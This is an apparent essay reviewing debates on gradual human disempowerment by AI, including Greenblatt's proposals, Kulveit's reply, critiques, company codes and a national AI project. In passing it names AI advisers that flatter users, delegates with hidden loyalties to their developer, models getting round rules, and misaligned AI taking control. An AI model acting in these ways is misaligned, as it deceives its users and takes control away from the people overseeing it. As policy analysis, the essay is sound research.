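Kulveit objects that formal ownership can outlast real control. For example, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects British taxes in the king's name. Medieval kings had a large say in setting customs duties and spending the revenue, but today's king has almost none. Another commenter replied that this change was hardly gradual, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The history shows that a title can survive the loss of its power, but it is weak evidence that power is lost gradually.

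### The intelligence curse

The *intelligence curse* is Drago and Laine's term for the tendency to invest less in people once AI generates the income. They named it after the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil. The idea overlaps heavily with gradual disempowerment, but Laine says the intelligence curse is about economic, military and political incentives, while gradual disempowerment also covers subtler changes in culture.

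Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed responses to both in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* in May 2025. He doubts that either would kill huge numbers of people or disempower everyone, and his own work focuses on misalignment. The post took him about an hour and a half and offers advice to people who are more worried than he is. He favours three measures:

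1. *Mandatory interoperability.* AI companies would have to let outside firms retrain their models in depth, without making the models public. Independent bodies would inspect the arrangement or hold secure copies of the models. The outside firms could then compete to offer the version most loyal to its users, much as phone companies sell services over a network that another company owns.
2. *AI representatives.* Everyone would have a capable AI system that advised them and acted for them. It would warn a shareholder that a company was slipping out of its owners' control, or a voter that elections were about to stop mattering.
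3. *Public awareness.* Companies would be more open, demonstrate what their models can do, and release new models more often. Frequent releases would also narrow the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI that represents the public.

Greenblatt thinks gradual disempowerment would be mostly solved if people had loyal AI representatives while they still had power. He gives low priority to several ideas that Kulveit and Douglas favour. For example, he would leave the theory of how to align a civilisation until later, when AI representatives could study it and coordinate its funding.

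He also gives low priority to AI that complements people, because companies already have huge incentives to make people more productive. He was the commenter who told Douglas that full automation would soon follow anyway. Douglas replied that he considered complementary AI neglected, but not the most important work. Douglas suspected a deeper disagreement, because he put more weight on AI's effects on society than the commenter did and thought the eventual form of AGI was easier to change.

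Laine sides with Douglas on the last point and thinks culture and chance account for closer to 50% than 5% of the race to build autonomous AI. If he is right, a good benchmark for human-AI teams could change what companies build, but it would achieve little if developers would build autonomous agents regardless. Nobody in the exchange offered a way to find out which is true.

The harshest comment under Greenblatt's post is about timing. Until AI surpasses people, a corporation's lawyers will get more out of AI than a tired worker with no interest in politics. Once it surpasses them, the worker will have already lost their bargaining power. Even a perfectly loyal representative can't do much for a client who has nothing to offer, as with the unemployed residents and the data centre.

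Another commenter replied that powerful groups also compete with each other, and some of them will want the public on their side. This is a good reason to act early, while each group still needs votes and workers. Someone else noted that access to retraining doesn't by itself reduce the AI companies' profits or give the public their newest models. Greenblatt's third measure helps give the public the newest models, but none of the three reduces profits much unless competition forces prices down.

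### When institutions have AI too

Kulveit replied to Greenblatt four days later, in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He asks readers to imagine that people currently hold 60% of the world's influence, companies 20% and states 20%. If every person gets an AI representative, companies and states will surely get them too and be able to afford better ones.

Rich organisations already hire better lawyers, but those lawyers are human, so someone suing a company can occasionally outwit them. Kulveit expects this to be much harder when the person has a cheap model and the company runs the best one available for as long as it likes.

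Companies may also gain more from AI than individuals because they work so badly at present. Information gets lost between departments, and employees have aims of their own. AI systems that share one goal could avoid much of this, but those representing individual citizens would still have different clients. Kulveit bets that it is "easier to upload Google, than to upload you".

The evidence on unequal AI negotiators is mixed, since the stronger model did not always get the larger share in Liang and Xu's experiments. Kulveit's research group tried to study bargaining between AI systems, but had to cut the project to almost nothing for lack of money. Experiments on AI bargaining would suit alignment researchers well, who already have the engineering skills, and the results could show whether giving everyone a basic AI representative is worth much.

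Kulveit still thinks representatives are better than nothing, but he believes people also need a state aligned with empowering its citizens. In comments under Davidson's post, he explains why single-principal alignment can't provide this. If a government's AI systems serve the institution as a whole, officials may just approve whatever the systems produce. If they serve the president personally, a republic starts to become a dictatorship.

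Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals, or why AI that serves the state wouldn't pursue its official purpose of protecting the public. Intermediate options are also possible, such as systems that need instructions from both a ministry and a court. But somebody has to design these arrangements, and making AI systems more obedient doesn't help the designers decide who should give the instructions.

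This is the best argument for a major shift, but it doesn't show where an extra researcher would be most useful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the problem would remain even if humanity survived the faster dangers, but he writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good solution and that "all known options seem horrible". Duvenaud also says that it is much harder to make progress on aligning a civilisation than on conventional alignment. Working on an important and neglected problem can still be a poor use of most researchers' time if nobody knows how to make progress on it.

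Duvenaud thinks people will most likely lose some of their influence gradually, then lose the rest quickly through misaligned AI or a coup. A sudden seizure of power becomes easier if the army is mostly automated and few citizens know what their government is doing. Conventional alignment research would help with the second stage even if it did nothing about the first.

One of the 2025 paper's authors adds in a reply to Davidson that solving alignment in principle may not be enough if aligned systems perform worse. Suppose an honest AI manager earns a firm 5% less than one that cuts corners. The firm's rivals will be tempted to use the one that cuts corners, even though everyone knows how to build the honest one. Narrowing this performance gap is ordinary alignment research, and it would relieve some of the competitive pressure behind gradual disempowerment.

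In its career profile, 80,000 Hours says that some people should probably focus on gradual disempowerment, mainly to understand it better, and suggests that historians, economists and political scientists may be as useful as machine learning specialists.

### What if people push back?

In August 2026, Jedlička published a critique of gradual scenarios, arguing that they are technologically deterministic because technology follows its own path and society mostly adapts. He borrows an image from a history of military technology: an invention opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it.

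Their decision depends on what they believe about AI as well as on what it can do. If customers believe that a healthy bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank does fail. Expectations about AI could have equally real effects. Jedlička calls the extreme case a *social singularity*, a sudden break in how a society works, caused by people's expectation of superintelligent AI. It could happen before anyone builds such a system, or even if nobody ever does.

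Besides popular resistance and differences between countries, he describes other mechanisms that could alter a steady decline. Some groups might organise in AI's defence, some people might become attached to AI systems, and some might react to pressure by doing the opposite. Forecasters should therefore consider many possible futures, including ones in which a trend reverses.

However, resistance requires a way to pressure a government, and AI may remove it. Duvenaud cites the Canadian truckers who drove to the capital during the pandemic and honked for weeks to protest a vaccine requirement. If trucks drive themselves, there will be no truckers to do this. Jedlička's point about expectations partly addresses this problem, since people can act on what they expect while they are still needed.

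A shock such as an AI scandal might also divide people instead of uniting them. Duvenaud notes that almost everyone agrees the pandemic was a disaster, but some blame governments for doing too little and others for doing too much.

This critique gives alignment researchers a reason to work with sociologists and to distrust forecasts of smooth change, but it doesn't show that their current work is misdirected or that people would keep their influence after a conflict.

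In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that how soon its effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on the technology alone. They expect AI to pull further ahead on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. They want institutional reform, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

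If they are right about the pace, legislatures and courts have more time to prepare, which helps Davidson's case for responding later, but only if those institutions use the time. As with Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, a country can be resilient without its citizens having any influence.

### What the responses need from alignment research

Some of the responses can't work without single-principal alignment. A delegate, or an AI that invests people's savings, could be worse than nothing if it secretly favours its developer, because its users would stop paying attention. Much of what Greenblatt and Krier propose therefore depends on research on deception and hidden loyalties. Mandatory interoperability would also require the methods to be cheap and simple enough for small firms to apply to someone else's model.

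Other responses need a different training goal. Users tended to approve of the Claude conversations that put their judgment at risk, so a developer who trains an AI adviser on approval can't count on it to deliver bad news. Researchers could test for this by giving an adviser a client who wants to sign away control of a company in return for ten comfortable years. They would check whether the adviser explains what the client would lose in the long term, even when clients rate that answer lower. A good result would make Davidson's flattering-AI scenario less likely.

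Greenblatt would still require safeguards to stop people from using customised models to build biological weapons. Duvenaud worries that governments will use this danger to justify much wider control. They might reserve for themselves AI that follows any order and leave citizens with versions that won't help organise an effective protest. He said his estimate of the chance of disaster would fall substantially if there were a technical way to block terrorism and other very destructive uses while letting AI serve its users in every other respect. He puts that chance at 70% to 80% by 2100, though he counts even a lively future without humans as a disaster.

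Many responses need no alignment research. Economists can measure the labour share, auditors can plant errors among AI decisions, and lawyers can write rules for automated courts. An alignment researcher would probably be less useful than a tax lawyer at designing a token tax.

These considerations favour a small shift in what alignment researchers work on. Most of their current work is still necessary, and few of the larger projects on gradual disempowerment are defined well enough to absorb many people. But alignment researchers already have skills needed to train AI advisers to protect users' long-term interests, measure how AI systems of unequal ability bargain, and build narrow safeguards against misuse.

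### What AI companies have done

Companies have so far concentrated on keeping people in control of individual systems. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) describes a draft code for Microsoft's own models that puts human control ahead of capability and completing tasks. A model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to finish it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

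Rules such as requiring a model to accept shutdown could make it safer for whoever operates it, but they don't determine how many people still have a say. A bank could replace 5,000 employees with AI that accepts shutdown at any moment, and the few directors able to shut it down would not want to.

In November 2026, company leaders argued publicly about how much power people should ever give to superintelligent AI. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over decisions to AI and think it often should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended human control without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

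Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he wants people to give up their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction works for a single car journey but is less helpful for gradual disempowerment, because AI could come to govern by completing tasks. Assessing one benefits claim is a task, but if AI assesses every claim, drafts the rules and hears the appeals, it runs the benefits system. To apply Amodei's principle, a company would have to look at all the tasks an institution hands over, not just one request at a time.

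Duvenaud thinks no single company can solve gradual disempowerment. Companies' safety commitments mostly cover sudden catastrophes, and it is unclear what a company should do if, say, everyone starts dating AI. But companies can monitor what is happening. He praises Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people do with its models, and would like more companies to publish such data in more detail.

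### A single national AI project

Gradual disempowerment also gives reason to reconsider some older proposals, such as not building AGI or delaying it. Krueger has worn T-shirts with the slogan "Just don't build AGI" at conferences, and Duvenaud would support a delay if everyone agreed to it. But he expects that in practice a delay would push most private development into government programmes. He thinks this would probably still be slightly better than the current race, but harder to recover from if someone with no concern for the public took over a programme.

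This is close to the single nationalised laboratory that Douglas says would reduce racing but increase the risk of a coup. He also expects such a laboratory to reduce misuse but leave society with less practice at defending itself against AI.

A table with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on which risks people count. The third row gives the chance of gradual disempowerment if neither of the first two disasters happens.

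| | Several companies race | One national project | One project with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes control | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| A small group seizes power | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Citizens gradually lose influence | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Chance of avoiding all three | 53% | 46% | 57% |

Someone who considered only misaligned AI would choose the national project. Adding the risk of a coup makes the race and the plain national project almost equal, each with about a 76% chance of avoiding both disasters. When gradual disempowerment is also included, the race looks better than the plain national project but worse than a national project with safeguards.

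A national project also ends the race in only one country. Two governments could agree to build AI together, but Davidson says one country's AI system would have to inspect all of the other's code and training data before it could confirm that the other's system would keep an agreement. The other country might refuse, because nobody has yet checked that the inspecting system won't pass on the secrets it sees.

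The safeguards could include giving parliament and the courts their own access to the project's models, and releasing public versions nearly as capable as the government's. Alignment researchers could contribute a test that lets a judge check whether a model would obey an unlawful order from the project's director.
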